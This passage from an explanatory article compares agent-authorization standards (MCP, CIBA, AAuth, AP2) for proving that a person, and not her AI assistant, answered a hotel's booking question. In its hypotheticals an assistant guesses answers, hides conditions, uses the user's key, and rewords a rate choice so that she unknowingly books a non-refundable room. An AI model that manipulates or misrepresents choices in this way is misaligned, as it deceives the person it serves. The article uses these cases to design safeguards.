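Under RFC 8693, the outermost `act` entry identifies the current agent, and any entries nested inside it identify earlier agents in the chain. A server must not base its access decision on those earlier agents, which are listed only for information. The hotel could therefore see that Maria's assistant had taken part, but it couldn't refuse access for that reason.

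These tokens also don't identify who answered a question. Maria's name appears in them because the agents are working for her, whether she picked the room or her assistant did. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on using existing standards for agents, would preserve the user's identity and context for access decisions and audit records. That could help someone investigate a disputed booking, but the hotel still couldn't tell from it who had written "B".

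Maria may not even have approved the agent's access. Auth0, which sells identity software, describes a method called XAA that moves this decision from the user to the organisation. An administrator approves certain agents in advance, and those agents can then get tokens on an employee's behalf without asking the employee each time. This spares people many prompts, and an employer may be entitled to decide which programs its staff connect, but a token issued this way is not evidence that an employee chose a particular hotel room.

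### MCP's plans for an absent user

MCP's August 2026 roadmap focuses on identifying the calling agent. Soria Parra and Delimarsky want servers to have a standard way to recognise agents that run as cloud services, act for an absent user or pass narrower authority to sub-agents. Many existing servers rely on manually pasted access keys or long-lived tokens.

The Model Context Protocol roadmap assigns this work to a new Agent Identity group, which was still forming. The group is to finish the specification for Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), which ties a token to a key so that a stolen token can't be used without the key. It will also work on Workload Identity Federation, so that an agent can connect under either its own identity or one that a user has delegated to it.

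With these changes, the hotel could be more confident that it was dealing with the travel company's real booking agent. The changes don't cover how that agent got its answer, so it can still guess instead of asking a person, though the hotel would know who was responsible.

### Asking the person directly

One way to stop an intermediary from answering is to contact the person through a separate channel. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), which the OpenID Foundation completed in 2021, was designed for programs that need a user's approval but don't run on the user's device. The program sends the user's login service a request that identifies the user. The service contacts the user, often through a phone app, and returns tokens to the program if the user approves. Identity products such as Keycloak support CIBA.

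If the travel company and Maria used the same login service, the booking agent could use Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) to reach her phone without going through her assistant. It could include a short "binding message", such as "Room B, 215 euros, refundable". The tokens it got back would be evidence that someone had authenticated as Maria and approved the request. But CIBA has no standard way for her to choose between options, so the agent would have to propose one room for approval and start again if she refused. The agent also writes the message, so it could leave out the cancellation terms.

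*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a "person server", a service that can pass on real questions to a person. The person chooses the server, which handles consent and can reach them by email, push notification or another message. Each agent has its own key and signs every request. AAuth is an Internet-Draft, a working document that expires after six months and that other documents may cite only as work in progress.

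An agent can send a question to the person server, which delivers it to the user and returns the answer. The draft's sample response contains only the sentence "Yes, go ahead with the refundable option." An agent that trusts the person server has good reason to believe that the user replied, but the response contains nothing the agent could show the hotel as proof.

AAuth also handles requests that arise further down a chain of services. If a booking service calls a payment service that needs the user to log in or consent on a web page, the booking service can pass the request back to the agent that called it. The booking service creates its own code for the user and its own address where the agent can check progress. Once the user has finished, the booking service completes the original call. This resembles A2A's chain of paused tasks, but it covers only steps that the user completes on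 a web page.

Questions in words take a different route. The service that controls access to a resource sends its question to the person server, which "triages who answers". The person server may answer from information it already has, ask the user, or pass the question to the agent. AAuth therefore lets a service that works for the user choose who answers, which is better than leaving the choice to whichever agent is in between. But the draft's reply format has only an action and a text, with no field for who wrote the text, so the party that asked still can't tell whether a person answered.

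A person server can also hold a "mission", a description of the job that it has approved, with the user's involvement where needed. Each mission has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. The hotel would receive the hash and the approver's address, but it isn't allowed to fetch the mission. It could tell that the booking belonged to some approved job, but only the person server could check whether 215 euros was within Maria's limit.

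### Signed mandates for payments

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, comes closest to proving what a person agreed to. It uses signed documents that it calls mandates. (A mandate in this sense is narrower than Maria's, because it covers only a purchase.)

In the original version of AP2, a merchant signs an offer listing the exact items and price. If the user is present, she reviews the offer and signs it with a key on her device, creating a "cart mandate". The hotel could check Maria's signature against its own offer. In a dispute over the booking, the payment company could look at the same document.

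A user who won't be present can sign an "intent mandate" in advance that describes what the agent may buy. A merchant that isn't sure it can meet the request may require her to return. She can then choose from specific items, which leads to a signed cart mandate, or answer further questions, which go into an updated intent mandate. A clarification request can therefore end in a document with her signature on it, which neither A2A nor MCP provides for.

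The code that Google first published for the intent mandate has a field for whether the purchase must be refundable, which defaults to false. If Maria's assistant never raised the subject, her signature would still be valid, and the mandate would look the same as one from a traveller who had thought about it and accepted a non-refundable purchase.

AP2 could settle which room Maria agreed to pay for, but most questions a coding agent asks don't involve a merchant or a price.

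### What a valid proof can miss

A signature shows that someone or something used a key to sign certain data. If the key is on Maria's phone and the phone requires her fingerprint each time, she probably took part. If her assistant can use the key whenever the phone is unlocked, the signature is much weaker evidence that she did. A login has the same weakness, because a browser can stay logged in after the user walks away.

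Even if Maria did press the button, she may not have understood the question. People approve familiar prompts without reading them, and a signature doesn't record how long someone thought. A fingerprint check may slow them down a little, but they can get used to that too.

A signature can be valid even if the assistant reworded the question. Suppose the hotel sends its two rates and the assistant turns them into "Save 35 euros on your room?" Maria agrees, and her phone signs "rate A", the hotel's label for the rate, but not the words she read. The hotel finds that the signature is valid and books a room she can't cancel.

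Signing the displayed text would help, because the hotel could compare it with its own question. But the program that controls the screen could display one text and sign another. A strict comparison would also reject a good translation, or a version that adds a useful reminder that Maria's visa hasn't arrived. The hotel would have to judge whether the new wording was fair, because cryptography can't determine that.

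In AAuth, a "person" can also be an organisation, and Hardt specifies that the person server passes some decisions to a suitable decision-maker, "human or AI". The person server should also remember earlier consent within a mission so it needn't ask again. A new token may therefore be based on consent given last week or on a model's decision.

Stronger proof also takes time. AAuth recommends that the token describing a request for access last no more than five minutes. If Maria takes longer to approve, the agent has to get a new one, although the remembered consent should spare her a second prompt. The IETF's *OAuth Scope Aggregation* (2026), another draft, is meant to reduce repeated prompts by having an agent work out the permissions a multi-step job needs and request them together. But a longer list is harder to read carefully, and the agent can't include a question it doesn't foresee,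 such as whether Maria would pay 35 euros more for a refundable room.

Verification also reduces privacy, because the more the hotel can verify about Maria, the more it learns about her and her software. A full list of agents might reveal her employer, her choice of assistant and the travel company's suppliers. AAuth recommends giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user, so that two hotels can't easily match their records. A pseudonym is usually enough for a question about refundability, because the hotel needs to know that its guest chose the rate but doesn't need her email address.

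### A verifiable answer to the hotel question

To be verifiable, Maria's answer would need to include the question, her choice and the limits of her permission. The table shows what a signed record might contain.

| Item | In Maria's case | Problem it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| A single-use question identifier | The hotel's question for this booking | Someone reuses an old answer |
| The offers, signed by the hotel | 180 euros non-refundable, 215 refundable | The price or terms change after she answers |
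| The text she saw | Both rates, and a note that B exceeds her limit | An intermediary hides a condition |
| Her answer and any condition | B, if the price is under 220 euros | The form drops her condition |
| Who answered, and how | Maria, by fingerprint on her phone | A model's guess passes for her choice |
| What the answer permits | One night at the conference, above her usual limit | An agent treats 220 as her new limit for every trip |
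| The recipient and an expiry time | This hotel, until six o'clock | Someone sends the answer elsewhere or too late |
| A signature over all of this | Made with a key the hotel can link to its guest | Someone edits the record |

Existing designs supply several of these items. MCP labels its questions, AP2 can combine a merchant's signed offer with a user's signature, and CIBA can reach a person's phone. Developers would still have to agree on a format that joins them. A2A could carry the record in an extension. With MCP, the hotel would have to add a field for the record to its form, because a response is supposed to match the form's schema.

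The hotel would also need a reason to trust Maria's key. If her assistant could create a new key and attach her name to it, the record would prove nothing about her. A login service, a bank or a wallet provider would have to vouch that the key belongs to her, and the hotel would have to believe it.

Minor questions don't need this much work. If the hotel asks whether Maria wants a high or a low floor, her assistant could sign the answer with its own key, identify itself as the answerer and cite the permission she gave it to settle such details. The hotel could accept that answer for the floor but require Maria's own signature before it sells her a booking she can't cancel.
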